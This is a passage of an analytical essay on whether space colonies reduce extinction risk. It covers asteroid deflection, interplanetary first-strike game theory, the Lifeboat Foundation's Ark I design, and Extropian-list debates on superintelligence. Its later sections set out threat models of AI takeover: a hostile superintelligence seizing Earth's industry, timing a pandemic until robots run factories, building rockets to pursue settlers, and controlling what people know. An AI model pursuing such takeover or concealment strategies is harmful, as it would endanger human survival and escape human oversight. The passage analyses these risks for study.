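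Roy replies that governments and companies will develop genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI whether or not anyone settles Mars. This is fair, but a colony could still speed up the work or give people another place to build a dangerous AI. He also notes that aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes can deliver nuclear weapons without passing through space. This answers the objection about today's weapons but not the more serious one about asteroids.

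Roy's best argument is that space colonies could keep a tyranny from becoming permanent. Without them, a world government modelled on North Korea would have no outside enemy to overthrow it. This would be a real benefit of colonies, since permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe. But it requires a colony strong enough to threaten Earth, which is what Deudney fears.

Roy himself worries about a deranged person in control of a starship. He writes that a space shuttle at 10 percent of the speed of light would be "a planet killer", but this is an exaggeration. A shuttle has a mass of about 100 tonnes, so its energy at that speed would be:

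**½ × 100,000 kg × (30,000,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules**

An asteroid about 550 metres wide, arriving at 20 km per second, carries the same energy. The simulated Bennu-type asteroids were that size, and their effects fell far short of extinction. A starship a thousand times heavier would carry as much energy as an asteroid more than 5 km wide, which would justify Roy's concern.

### The deflection dilemma

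In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They thought misuse could be a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. They supported the search for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system before anyone needed it.

Someone who wanted to misuse such a system would have many more asteroids to choose from than the few that would hit Earth anyway. The number that pass within a given distance of Earth grows with the square of that distance. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so for each asteroid that hits Earth, about 3,600 (60²) pass closer than the Moon. The true number is somewhat lower, because Earth's gravity pulls in some near misses. Asteroids of 1 km or more hit Earth once in 500,000 years on average, but one passes inside the Moon's orbit about every 140 years.

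For asteroids of 10 km or more, the same calculation gives one close pass about every 42,000 years. Someone who wanted to cause extinction would therefore have to wait a very long time, or move a huge asteroid from much farther away. For the next few centuries, the deflection dilemma mainly concerns disasters that would kill many people but not everyone.

Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because the attacker has to hit a target 12,700 km wide after years of flight, while a defender only has to make it miss. With pushes as weak as DART's, the attack would take decades, and astronomers could notice the changed orbit and alert defenders to push the asteroid back.

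Settlement weakens these safeguards. If miners regularly moved asteroids between Mars and the asteroid belt, astronomers would find it harder to spot one aimed as a weapon, and many more people would have engines that could move one.

The chance that an undiscovered asteroid of 1 km or more will hit Earth this century is about 1 in 90,000. A deflection system that stopped every such impact would still make people less safe if the chance of someone using it to cause a similar one were higher than that. No one can show that the chance of misuse over a hundred years is below 1 in 90,000. This supports Sagan and Ostro's position, at least while searches continue to find no asteroid on a collision course.

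### Torres on mistrust

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, developed Deudney's concern about divided settlements in a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*, summarised in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres expects people on different worlds to become less alike, partly through evolution but mostly through technology that changes their bodies and minds. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until the populations could no longer understand or trust one another.

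Mistrust then leads to a security dilemma. One world builds weapons for defence, its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for an attack and builds more, and both end up less safe. On Earth, people escape this problem by accepting a common authority with police and courts. Torres thinks no government could serve as that authority between the stars. A message to the planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light years away, takes 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take 80.

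The remaining hope is to deter attacks by threatening to destroy any attacker, but Torres expects this to fail as well. With billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked, and new weapons have often appeared before any defence against them. A world might then strike first out of fear rather than malice.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* reaches a similar conclusion from the number of settlements. If each of 100,000 independent settlements has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a disaster that could destroy the galaxy, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent per century. Both arguments concern a very distant future, and neither shows that one city on Mars would be dangerous.

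The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković makes this his main complaint in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that Torres treats the solar system, the galaxy and the space between galaxies alike, although a communication delay of minutes or hours hardly hinders a government, and delays of years or decades would be comparable to those ancient empires faced. Ćirković calls it unsupported and naive to think that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will.

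He also thinks that interstellar war makes little sense. An invading fleet would use a lot of resources on its long journey, while the defenders could draw on their whole planetary system. Anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. He calculates that destroying the Milky Way by scattering its stars would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take at least ten million years.

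These are good arguments against wars of conquest, but an attacker who acts out of fear does not want to conquer anything, and destroying a planet may be much easier than occupying it. Ćirković expects future minds to lose the aggression that humans evolved, but fear could still lead them to attack, because Torres's security dilemma can arise between peaceful neighbours.

Ćirković's objection about diversity is stronger. If differences between peoples lead to war, they should do so on Earth too, where enemies are much closer. To prevent that, someone would have to suppress diversity at home, a conclusion he finds repugnant. Torres could answer that people on Earth can at least share a government, but people on Mars could share one too.

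### First strikes as a game

The writer Forrest Landry argues, in an essay quoted in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023), that two planets would be enough for a war. According to Landry, the communication delay between Earth and Mars will make their cultures and technologies diverge until neither can keep track of the other's weapons. Each will know only that the other could destroy it at any moment, without warning or defence, and he says one of them will then "for sure" strike first.

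A simple game shows what this claim requires. Earth and Mars each choose to wait or to strike. Each gets 10 points for peace, 6 for destroying the other and surviving, and 0 for being destroyed. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so each gets 3 points on average. Earth's score comes first in each cell, and all the values are invented.

| | Mars waits | Mars strikes |
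|---|---|---|
| Earth waits | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Earth strikes | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Earth is sure that Mars will wait, Earth should wait too, because 10 is more than 6. If Earth is sure that Mars will strike, Earth should strike, because 3 is more than 0. Both peace and war are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. If x is the chance, in Earth's view, that Mars will strike, Earth's average scores are:

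- **waiting:** 10 × (1 − x)
- **striking:** 6 × (1 − x) + 3x = 6 − 3x

Waiting is better when x is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. So a first strike is not certain even when both sides are totally vulnerable.

Landry's argument becomes more convincing over long periods. If Earth expects a 1 percent chance of attack every year, its chance of getting through a century is only 37 percent, so waiting is worth 3.7 points, compared with 6 for striking now. Striking is worth more once the yearly chance exceeds about 0.5 percent, so two worlds could be fairly sure of peace in any given year and still have a reason to attack.

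This result depends on the assumptions that a strike always works and that the attacker loses nothing but the peace. The next table returns to the single choice and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Striking pays if x is above |
|---|---|
| No retaliation, as in the first table | 57% |
| The victim destroys the attacker in half of all cases | 82% |
| The victim destroys the attacker in nine cases out of ten | 97% |
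| No retaliation, but the attacker loses vital trade (surviving alone is worth 2) | 89% |

The most effective remedy is a survivable second strike, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy before their owner can retaliate. Nuclear submarines serve this purpose on Earth. If retaliation were certain, an attacker would gain nothing by striking first.

Inspection works by lowering x. Mars is close enough to Earth for each side to keep permanent inspectors on the other planet. Commenters on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* note that the signal delay is at most 22 minutes. A spy's report about a secret weapon would therefore arrive only slightly later than on Earth.

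The same commenters disagree about whether a surprise attack is possible. One argues that telescopes would reveal an attacking fleet days or months in advance, so nobody would gain by striking first. Another replies that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys, or spread a deadly virus first and send the warheads two days later. But a few days' warning is enough for the defenders to launch a counterattack, which makes even a successful strike unattractive. A very fast weapon or an undetected virus would remove the warning, and Landry's case is strongest for such weapons.

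Trade would also help prevent war, because a colony that needs spare parts from Earth has a strong reason not to destroy it. But a colony meant to protect against extinction must be able to survive without Earth. The self-sufficiency that would let it survive an asteroid destroying Earth would also let it survive destroying Earth itself.

Landry also assumes that the two sides are equally vulnerable, but that would not become true for a long time. Earth could destroy a young colony with a few warheads. The colony would struggle to kill everyone on Earth, where even 4,400 warheads would leave food for more than a billion people. Striking first would therefore make no sense for the colony, and Earth would have little reason to fear it.

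A rising colony might worry Earth more. *Colder Wars*, an essay that considers pre-emptive strikes in space almost guaranteed, compares this to the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had built up a nuclear arsenal. The United States had a strong military reason to attack but did not. This is a single case and subject to survivorship bias, but it is some evidence that pre-emptive strikes are not certain.

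### Who the lifeboat is for

Some critics object more to the claim that colonies would save "humanity" than to the danger of colonies. They ask who would get a place and who "we" refers to in such plans. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, calls this a rhetorical trick. He writes that nobody in a shipwreck asks "A lifeboat for whom?" and that nobody asked which humanity the eradication of smallpox would save. He also points out that the sceptics themselves use "we" to mean all of humanity, as in the subtitle of the Weinersmiths' book.

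Ćirković is right that a refuge has to work before it matters who gets a place in it, and that the critics use the word inconsistently. But the comparison with smallpox is weak, because eradicating smallpox protected people everywhere, while a colony would leave everyone on Earth to die.

Who lives in the colony also affects its safety. If one country or company chose all the settlers, its enemies would have a reason to attack the colony. Sharing the colony among many countries would leave fewer enemies with a reason to attack, though the settlers might find it harder to agree.

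### The effect on c and a

A war between worlds adds to the risk of extinction only if it kills the people on both. If a self-sufficient colony destroyed Earth and lived on, billions would die but humanity would survive. The contribution to a is therefore:

**a = w × e × f**

Here w is the chance of such a war in a century, e is the chance that it kills everyone on Earth, and f is the chance that the colony then dies too, from the attack or because it cannot survive without Earth.

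Weapons that guarantee retaliation make war less likely, but they also make a war more likely to destroy both sides. Suppose, as an invented example, that without such weapons w is 5 percent, e is 10 percent and f is 40 percent. The formula then gives an added risk of 0.2 percent. If the weapons reduce w to 1 percent but raise f to 95 percent, the added risk is just under 0.1 percent. Deterrence therefore cuts the added risk by about half, although w falls by four fifths.

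The colony's benefit against nuclear war on Earth is smaller than either figure. If p is Ord's 1 in 1,000, c is 20 percent and s is 50 percent, the colony removes a risk of 0.04 percent. Protection from nuclear war is therefore a poor reason to build a colony that might fight Earth.

A base that depends on cargo ships cannot threaten Earth, so the danger would grow as the colony gained its own industry. That leaves time for treaties on inspection and on moving asteroids. The 2022 research essay on settlement and existential risk also recommends acting early, to influence settlement plans before they are fixed. It predicts that people will settle space out of curiosity, pride, profit and national rivalry, with survival as a minor motive. The priority should be to stop a disaster in one settlement from spreading to the others, which means accepting a trade-off between safety and profit. Closer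 trade makes war less attractive, but it also means that one world's collapse can bring down another.

Whether the added risk of war is acceptable depends on how much a colony protects against other disasters. In the earlier example, with a 1 percent chance of a deadly pandemic and no refuges on Earth, a colony lowered the risk of extinction by 0.35 percentage points. That is more than the 0.2 points that a war between worlds adds in the worse case above. With good refuges on Earth, the colony lowered the risk by only 0.07 points, which is less than even the lower figure for war.

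## The Lifeboat Foundation's Ark I and its critics in the Singularity community

The Lifeboat Foundation exists to prevent human extinction, a minor motive in most plans for settling space. Eric Klien, an online dating entrepreneur, founded it as a nonprofit in Nevada in 2002. He had earlier started the Atlantis Project, a failed plan for a floating libertarian city. The foundation proposed Ark I, a space station that would keep about a thousand people alive if Earth became uninhabitable.

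Ark I remains a design. By 2011 the Foundation had raised a little over $500,000 and spent most of it on conferences and publications. The International Space Station, which usually houses seven people, cost more than $100 billion.

### Grey goo

The disaster most closely linked to the ark is grey goo, in which self-copying nanomachines consume the biosphere without intelligence or plan. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In his example, a microscopic machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, and by then a single machine has become:

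**2³⁶ = about 69 billion machines**

At that rate, the machines would outweigh Earth within two days. But they would run short of raw material and energy long before that, and nobody has built one. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories using nanotechnology would not need machines that can reproduce in the wild, and that somebody would have to design such machines on purpose. They therefore seem more likely to be built as a weapon than to arise by accident.

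Grey goo, if it is possible, is a good case for the lifeboat strategy because it can't plan a journey or build a rocket. A colony would be safe from it unless a ship carried some of the machines there.

### The design of Ark I

In *Ark I*, Dickey, Doehring and Globus name nanoweapons and particle accelerator mishaps as disasters that the station should outlast. Some people have feared that an accelerator could create a black hole that swallows Earth, or set off vacuum collapse. Physicists consider both extremely unlikely, because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without doing either. A distant colony might survive the black hole, but not vacuum collapse.

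| Feature | Plan for Ark I |
|---|---|
| Permanent residents | 1,000, with 250 in each of four wheels |
| Visitors | Up to 500, mostly in a weightless central section |
| Wheels | 150 metres in radius, turning 2.4427 times a minute |
| Air | One third of normal pressure, 60% oxygen |
| Power | Solar panels and four nuclear reactors |
| First location | Earth orbit, 400 km up |

The wheels turn so that the floor pushes on the residents as the ground does on Earth. The strength of this artificial gravity depends on the rate of turning, ω (in radians per second), and the distance from the hub, r:

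**a = ω² × r**

At 2.4427 turns a minute, the angular velocity ω is 0.2558 radians per second, so the acceleration 150 metres from the hub is 0.2558² × 150 = 9.8 metres per second squared. This is normal gravity, as Dickey and colleagues intend. They also want 0.7 of normal gravity in the inner rooms, which would be 105 metres from the hub.

The arithmetic is right, but the claim that residents would not notice the spin is doubtful. The rim moves at about 38 metres per second. Somebody jogging along it at 3 metres per second would feel 16 percent heavier going with the spin and 15 percent lighter going against it. A wheel turning once a minute would be gentler but would need a radius of 895 metres, about six times as large.

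The air would be breathable, since 60 percent oxygen at a third of normal pressure supplies almost as much oxygen as air at sea level. Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, used a similar mixture. But Dickey and colleagues rely on the nitrogen to suppress fires, and the air would contain only about a sixth as much nitrogen as air on Earth.

Radiation shielding would be a much larger expense. The designers would use either powerful magnetic fields or ten tons of material for every square metre of hull. They don't give the hull's area, but if each wheel were a ring 45 metres deep and 10 metres wide, the four wheels would have a surface of roughly 350,000 square metres and need about 3.5 million tonnes of shielding. That is three and a half times the cargo that Musk estimated for a city of a million people on Mars. Dickey and colleagues would take most of it from the Moon or asteroids,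 so the lifeboat would depend on a space mining industry that does not exist yet.

They also give a political reason for building the ark. They expect people on Earth to lose their privacy as individuals gain access to more powerful weapons, because billions of lives could depend on what one person does. A couple of thousand people who trusted one another could live without surveillance. Deudney predicts the opposite for sealed habitats, and his reasoning seems stronger, since even trusted settlers have children whom nobody selected.

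### A lifeboat a few hours from Earth

Dickey and colleagues call the ark self-sustaining but also count "rapid resupply from Earth" among the advantages of building in orbit. Supplies would arrive within hours, compared with days for the Moon and months for Mars. Tourists could visit, and the settlers could sell energy and materials to Earth.

These are good ways to pay for a space station, but quick deliveries from Earth weaken the incentive to become self-sufficient, as they do on the Moon. If a catastrophe struck Earth, a station funded by tourism would lose its income and its supply of spare parts at once.

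The first orbit has other drawbacks for a refuge:

- **Drag.** Traces of air slow anything that flies 400 km up. The International Space Station, at about the same height, needs regular engine burns to stay there. A station that ran out of propellant would eventually fall to Earth.
- **Darkness.** Dickey and colleagues write that there is no night in orbit. This is nearly true far from Earth, but at 400 km a station can spend about 36 minutes of each 92-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. It would need batteries or its reactors, and both wear out or run down.
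- **Missiles.** In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites about 480 km up with a missile fired from the ground. A country at war could do the same to the ark.
- **Contamination.** A shuttle that arrives a few hours after launch gives the residents almost no time to discover that it is carrying a virus or a nanomachine.

The designers have an answer. They plan to move the ark and its successors farther from Earth as the project progresses, so that the settlers would have help nearby while they learned to live alone. This is a sensible order, and a Mars colony could not follow it. But moving the ark would be difficult. A slow spiral out of Earth's gravity from that height takes a change in speed of about 7.7 km per second. With ion engines that expel their propellant at 30 km per second, each tonne of station would need:

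**e^(7.7 / 30) − 1 = 0.29 tonnes of propellant**

Moving the 3.5 million tonnes of shielding alone would take about a million tonnes of propellant. The builders would do better to move a light station first and add most of the shielding afterwards. The station would also need more shielding then, because Earth's magnetic field would no longer deflect part of the radiation.

Each wheel also has its own ecosystem and thrusters, and Dickey and colleagues write that it could survive indefinitely if the rest of the station were destroyed. This is good protection against a fire or a collision, but 250 people would then have to run a nuclear reactor, a farm and a spacecraft without any supplies. Dickey and colleagues do not explain how the survivors would make new parts.

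### Den Otter's plan to flee to Mars

Ark I's designers name two disasters, neither of which involves an intelligent adversary. The best-known argument that a colony would fail against such an adversary predates the Lifeboat Foundation. The critics were not writing about Ark I, so readers have to piece the dispute together from separate statements.

Many of these appeared on the Extropian mailing list, where people who hoped to overcome the limits of human biology discussed future technology. They expected a "Singularity", the arrival of minds so far beyond the human level that nobody could predict what came next. They called such minds Powers. A Power could be an AI, or a person who had "uploaded" (moved their mind into a computer) and then improved that mind.

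In March 1999, the year before he helped found the Singularity Institute, 19-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control. He proposed creating a smarter-than-human mind before the war began.

In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a member writing as den Otter (1999) instead wanted a spacecraft that could carry people to safety and support them for at least ten years. He suggested colonising Mars with a larger version of Mars Direct, the engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for small expeditions. The settlers would continue research on uploading, so that they could become Powers themselves.

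Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology too much and the Powers too little. He compared the two threats to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He considered every Power except himself an unacceptable danger, because ordinary people would be completely at its mercy. His plan for a base on Mars fits badly with this view, because the base might protect settlers from people with nanotechnology, but he gave no reason to think that it would protect them from a Power.

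Yudkowsky (1999), replying in the same thread, called the plan "impractical" and put its probability at effectively zero. He thought the most anyone could hope for was an O'Neill-style orbital colony that supported itself with nanotechnology. He also asked why he should help build a colony if den Otter would be the only one to become a Power.

Yudkowsky argued that grey goo would certainly kill everyone it reached, while a Power might be kind. If Powers were always hostile, he reasoned, only the first person to become one would survive, and den Otter's chance of being that person was one in six billion, or at most one in a hundred with every advantage. He concluded that den Otter would do better to help create an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

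On these assumptions, a 2 percent chance that the AI would be benevolent is enough to justify building it. The argument is weak because it considers too few options. Someone who expects no nanotechnological war can wait until researchers know how to make an AI safe, so for them a 98 percent chance of disaster is a terrible bet. No such war had happened by 2015. Yudkowsky later reversed his position, and in 2025 he published a book with Nate Soares arguing that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

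### "Dumb" and "smart" disasters

Four days after that exchange, Billy Brown, another member of the list, distinguished between "dumb" and "smart" disasters in *Space Colony Survival* (Brown, 1999). He took den Otter's colony to be insurance against dumb disasters such as grey goo, but wrote that a smart one "would build its own spacecraft and come looking for you". Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

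In the formula, c is low for a distant colony in a dumb disaster, which reaches the settlers only by accident, but it can be close to 1 in a smart disaster, however far away they live. This difference does not depend on how destructive the disaster is on Earth. Grey goo could leave less alive there than a hostile AI would and still be easier to escape.

Brown thought a colony would be a very good idea against disasters with no intelligence behind them if anyone could build one that lasted, but he doubted that anyone could. His colony had to keep people alive and also carry on science until it reached its own Singularity. He estimated how many people each part of the task would need.

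| Task or limit | Brown's estimate in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Keep most of current science going | Tens of thousands of the best minds, or a few hundred thousand more typical researchers |
| Run a barely viable economy | Several hundred thousand people |
| Run a versatile economy | Millions of top-flight people, or tens of millions of average ones |
| People a worldwide effort could settle on Mars at once | A few hundred |
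| The same after 20 years of much cheaper launches | A few thousand |

Even the optimistic case fell short by a factor of at least 100 in people and 10,000 in mass. Musk's later figure of a million lies between Brown's two estimates for an economy, but Brown gave no detailed calculation for his estimates, so the agreement is weak evidence for either man's figures.

His more original point was that the technologies that could close the gap would also create the disasters that the settlers wanted to escape. He thought people would need to become at least a hundred times richer, or to have advanced nanotechnology or human-level AI. Nanotechnology would reduce the mass they had to launch, and AI would do much of the work. But if human-level AI were cheap and easy to build, superintelligence would become a problem before grey goo was possible.

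Brown saw one way people could build colonies in time. Industrial automation and moderately advanced nanotechnology would have to arrive while AI remained very hard to build, and people would have to solve the problem of grey goo first. By 2026 AI had advanced much further than molecular nanotechnology, which is closer to the order he feared.

### A few hundred specialists

In his reply, *Re: Space Colony Survival*, den Otter (1999) accepted Brown's description of the colony's purpose but rejected the numbers. He argued that millions of people are needed to support millions, but that a couple of hundred could support themselves if they gave up everything except the tools for bare survival.

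He thought that Mars would be easier than a space station such as Russia's Mir, because Mars has gravity, firm ground and raw materials for air and water. Settlers could eat greenhouse crops and insects, and uncrewed ships could deliver spare parts years in advance. He expected several hundred technically trained people, with their lives at stake, to find ways to repair broken parts, as Mir's crews had.

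Mir is a poor example because more than 60 cargo ships supplied it and its crews could go home. The crews showed that people can improvise for a few weeks with a good stock of parts, but den Otter's settlers would need to do so for decades.

Den Otter expected the settlers to leave once nanotechnology was practical and to take samples of it with them, so he was not relying on 1999 technology to found a lasting civilisation. Their stores would last several decades, and in that time they would have to use nanotechnology to produce what they needed indefinitely, upload their minds into sturdier machines, or find another solution. If all else failed, the last survivors would load their frozen colleagues into a ship and send it towards a part of space where intelligent life seemed most likely.

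The plan is therefore a race between research and dwindling supplies. If the settlers have a chance h of making the necessary breakthrough each year, and stores for T years, their chance of success is:

**s = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ**

For illustration, suppose the yearly chance is 5 percent and supplies last 30 years. Then s is about 79 percent. With a yearly chance of 1 percent, s is only 26 percent. Den Otter and Brown differ mainly in their guesses about h, and nobody in 1999 had evidence for any value. A small group's chance would also change from year to year, because the group could lose its only expert in a vital subject.

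The two men disagreed less about AI. Den Otter agreed that superintelligence might arrive before grey goo became possible. He called this an almost worst-case and "unfortunately fairly likely scenario", but did not think it was an excuse for giving up.

### What each side conceded

A year later den Otter stated the limitation more plainly. He still thought that advanced technology would probably kill everyone sooner or later and that getting to space looked like the only way out, but he added that it "won't help you much against AI, of course, just nano" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*). He concluded that it never hurts to try. That is true only if the colony adds no danger (*a* = 0), and Deudney and Landry both give reasons why it might add some.

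Yudkowsky replied by proposing an alternative to running away, a "Sysop Mind" ("sysop" is short for "system operator"). This AI would remain more intelligent than every other mind and prevent them from harming one another. Den Otter could upload himself and do nearly anything he liked except attack anybody.

Den Otter had often objected that any mind must want to survive and would therefore treat other minds as rivals. Yudkowsky answered that wanting to survive, or even to stay ahead, does not require taking all the resources. An AI whose goals included giving every human the chance to flourish would defeat its own purpose by killing them. A powerful AI could therefore coexist with people if it had the right goals, but this argument leaves open whether programmers could give it those goals, and Yudkowsky admitted a significant probability that something would override them.

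Unlike a colony, the Sysop would replace many partly independent risks with a single risk that all worlds share. It would protect everyone, including people on other worlds, from plagues, wars and grey goo. But if its goals were wrong, a second planet under its rule would offer no protection.

Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, made his own concession in August 2001. Another member had suggested a refuge in space, out of reach of anyone who might hunt its residents down. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Benefits of space access*, agreed that self-sufficient colonies, especially outside Earth orbit, would make the species "significantly less vulnerable" to several existential risks, including plagues and nanotechnological warfare, but warned that a great many people might still die.

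He did not mention AI in that message, either as a danger that colonies would reduce or as one they would not. His agreement is compatible with his dismissal of den Otter's plan in 1999, because he had doubted then that anyone could build the colony and was now describing the benefit of having one. By 2001 the two men agreed that an independent colony would help against plagues or nanotechnology, but they still disagreed about whether to work on escaping from Earth or on designing the first superintelligence.

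### People with a place in both camps

The Foundation's supporters overlapped with the people who worked on AI risk. In October 2006 Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* article named Michael Anissimov as the Foundation's fundraising director and Michael Vassar as its director of long-term strategy. Both later worked for the Singularity Institute, Vassar as its president. The Foundation's advisory board had 221 members at the time, including AI researchers, philosophers and three Nobel laureates.

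The article described colonies as a fallback if other defences failed, and listed an AI programme among the Foundation's plans. That programme is now AIShield, under which the Foundation supports the proposal for "Friendly AI" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. A Friendly AI would have goals that keep it beneficial to people even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are.

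The Foundation adds its own requirement that such systems should have enough empathy to feel people's pain and share their hopes. The AI would have to care about people as well as understand their feelings, since a hostile mind could use the same understanding to deceive them.

Combining these projects makes sense for an organisation that worries about many risks. If NanoShield and BioShield fail to stop nanoweapons and plagues, a bunker or an ark might still save some people. AIShield has no comparable backup. If the effort to build a Friendly AI fails and a hostile superintelligence takes over, the people on the ark will face the disaster against which Brown and den Otter agreed that distance helps least.

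### Aaronson's refusal and the charge of alarmism

In October 2005 Klien invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join the advisory board. Aaronson declined and gave three reasons in *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005). He thought the risk of grey goo was small and was sceptical of detailed predictions that resembled science fiction. He also considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and the spread of nuclear weapons more pressing.

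His remaining reason was that nobody can tell which precautions would work against such unlikely events. He suggested that an ark might reveal humanity's existence to hostile aliens, and that the only effective weapon against their warships might be the grey goo that people had banned for safety. He didn't think this was likely, but he could not say whether it was more or less likely than the disasters Klien feared.

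The argument works against building an ark because of a single far-fetched story, since an equally far-fetched story can always point the other way. It works less well against a colony that would help with many disasters. Plagues and asteroids are both reasons to have people elsewhere, and the alien scenario does not cancel them out unless there is reason to think it comparably likely. One commenter similarly argued that an ark might also help with the dangers Aaronson considered more pressing. Aaronson replied that one also has to consider how unlikely a working ark is, citing the failure of Biosphere 2 and the lack of interest in permanently settling Antarctica, which would be much easier.

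Another commenter returned to the subject of AI, writing that robots far more intelligent than people could easily chase down anyone who fled in a spaceship, or could persuade them not to leave. An AI that controlled what people knew about the danger might never need to chase anyone.

In a post for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, Patrick Salsbury supported the idea of space arks but found the Foundation's language alarmist. He quoted its FAQ, in which the Foundation called grey goo "inevitable" and concluded that the end of life was too. He doubted that frightening people was a productive way to interest them in space.

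The claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with the Foundation's work, because NanoShield would be pointless if nobody could prevent the disaster. Klien was very pessimistic, writing in a 2007 blog post that no civilisation had yet survived what he called the "Religion of Science" and that he hoped to save at least some people from it. He added that he had phrased the Foundation's mission statement in favour of science to attract support.

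### Musk, Hassabis and the AI that could follow

Brown's point about pursuit reached a much larger audience through a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's fight-and-fears for the future of Artificial Intelligence*, the two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. They talked in the canteen. No recording is known, and journalists and biographers have published several versions of the conversation.

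In Isaacson's version, Musk explained that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, and Musk fell silent. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers and destroy humanity on Mars too. According to the article, Musk was speechless because he had not thought of this danger.

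*Vanity Fair* had told the story differently in 2017, in an article whose opening Bill Taylor reprinted in a financial magazine. In that version, Musk himself raises the danger and suggests Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turns on humanity. Hassabis, amused, replies that the AI would simply follow people there. The two versions conflict on whether Musk had already thought of AI, but both include the objection that matters for a colony.

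Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby gave the most specific wording at a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said an AI that wanted to follow Musk to Mars would "just build its own rocket". Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for his book, but he was not in the canteen for the original conversation, and the wording may have changed as the story was retold.

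The effect on Musk is also uncertain. Metz and colleagues write that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, and Mallaby says that he tried to buy the company. But Musk testified in court in April 2026 that his concerns about AI had crystallised in 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this was the reason OpenAI exists. An investment in 2012 or soon after does not contradict this, since he could have worried about AI for years before starting his own laboratory.

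The investor Peter Thiel, who had backed both men's companies, claims in an interview reproduced by New Savanna (2025) that Musk took even longer, until 2024, to process the remark. But Thiel applies the idea of pursuit to politics. UnHerd (2025) quotes him as saying that Musk came to believe "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow settlers to Mars. According to Gizmodo, Thiel concluded that Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political project, an alternative to life under governments on Earth.

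A colony that runs on Earth's software and is subject to Earth's laws may well fail to escape Earth's politics, but this could happen without anyone dying. Thiel's account therefore has little bearing on extinction. It also doesn't show that Musk gave up the lifeboat strategy, which SpaceX still endorses in its 2026 prospectus. The company is working toward a colony, but through its large investments in AI it is also helping to build the technology that Hassabis had warned could follow the colonists.

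Hassabis's remark is about a superintelligence's abilities, while Musk's answer in the *Vanity Fair* version is about its choices. Musk says there are scenarios in which an AI would not follow people to Mars.

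## How a hostile superintelligence could reach a colony

Hassabis and Brown each put the objection in a sentence or so. Written out in full, the argument that a hostile superintelligence could pursue people to a colony has four premises:

1. After taking over Earth, the superintelligence controls enough industry to build and launch spacecraft.
2. It can reach any place that people can fly to, and get there faster.
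3. It can wait as long as it needs to.
4. A colony can neither hide from a far more capable attacker nor defend itself against one.

If all four are true, c is close to 1 for this disaster. The argument also rests on the assumption that the superintelligence would want to reach the colony, which depends on its goals, not its powers. The table separates the claims that physics supports from the assumptions about the superintelligence.

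| Premise | Support from physics | Assumption about the mind |
|---|---|---|
| It controls Earth's industry | None | It can run mines, power stations and factories without people |
| It gets there faster | Machines need no air or food and can withstand much stronger acceleration | It can design and build such machines |
| It can wait | A machine that makes repairs and copies can outlast any crew | It still cares about events many years away |
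| The colony cannot hide or fight | Habitats give off heat, and a leak can kill everyone inside | It is much better than people at searching, planning and fighting |

The assumption about industry is easy to overlook. An AI would need less ability to kill everyone on Earth than to keep itself running afterwards. If it released a deadly virus while people still ran the power stations, the electricity would fail soon after they died, and the AI's computers would stop. Settlers on Mars would then face only the pandemic. To pursue them, the AI would have to be self-sufficient, as a colony must be, although it would have Earth's existing factories to use. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this problem and wait until robots could run the power stations and factories.

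An answer in *Could humanity be saved by sending people to other planets*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI that had killed everyone on Earth could probably take over a fragile Mars settlement without much difficulty. The writer allows for an exception if people learn to control AI well enough to guarantee that it leaves Mars alone but not well enough to protect Australia. The writer considers this extremely unlikely, and it is hard to think of a safeguard that would work in one place and not the other.

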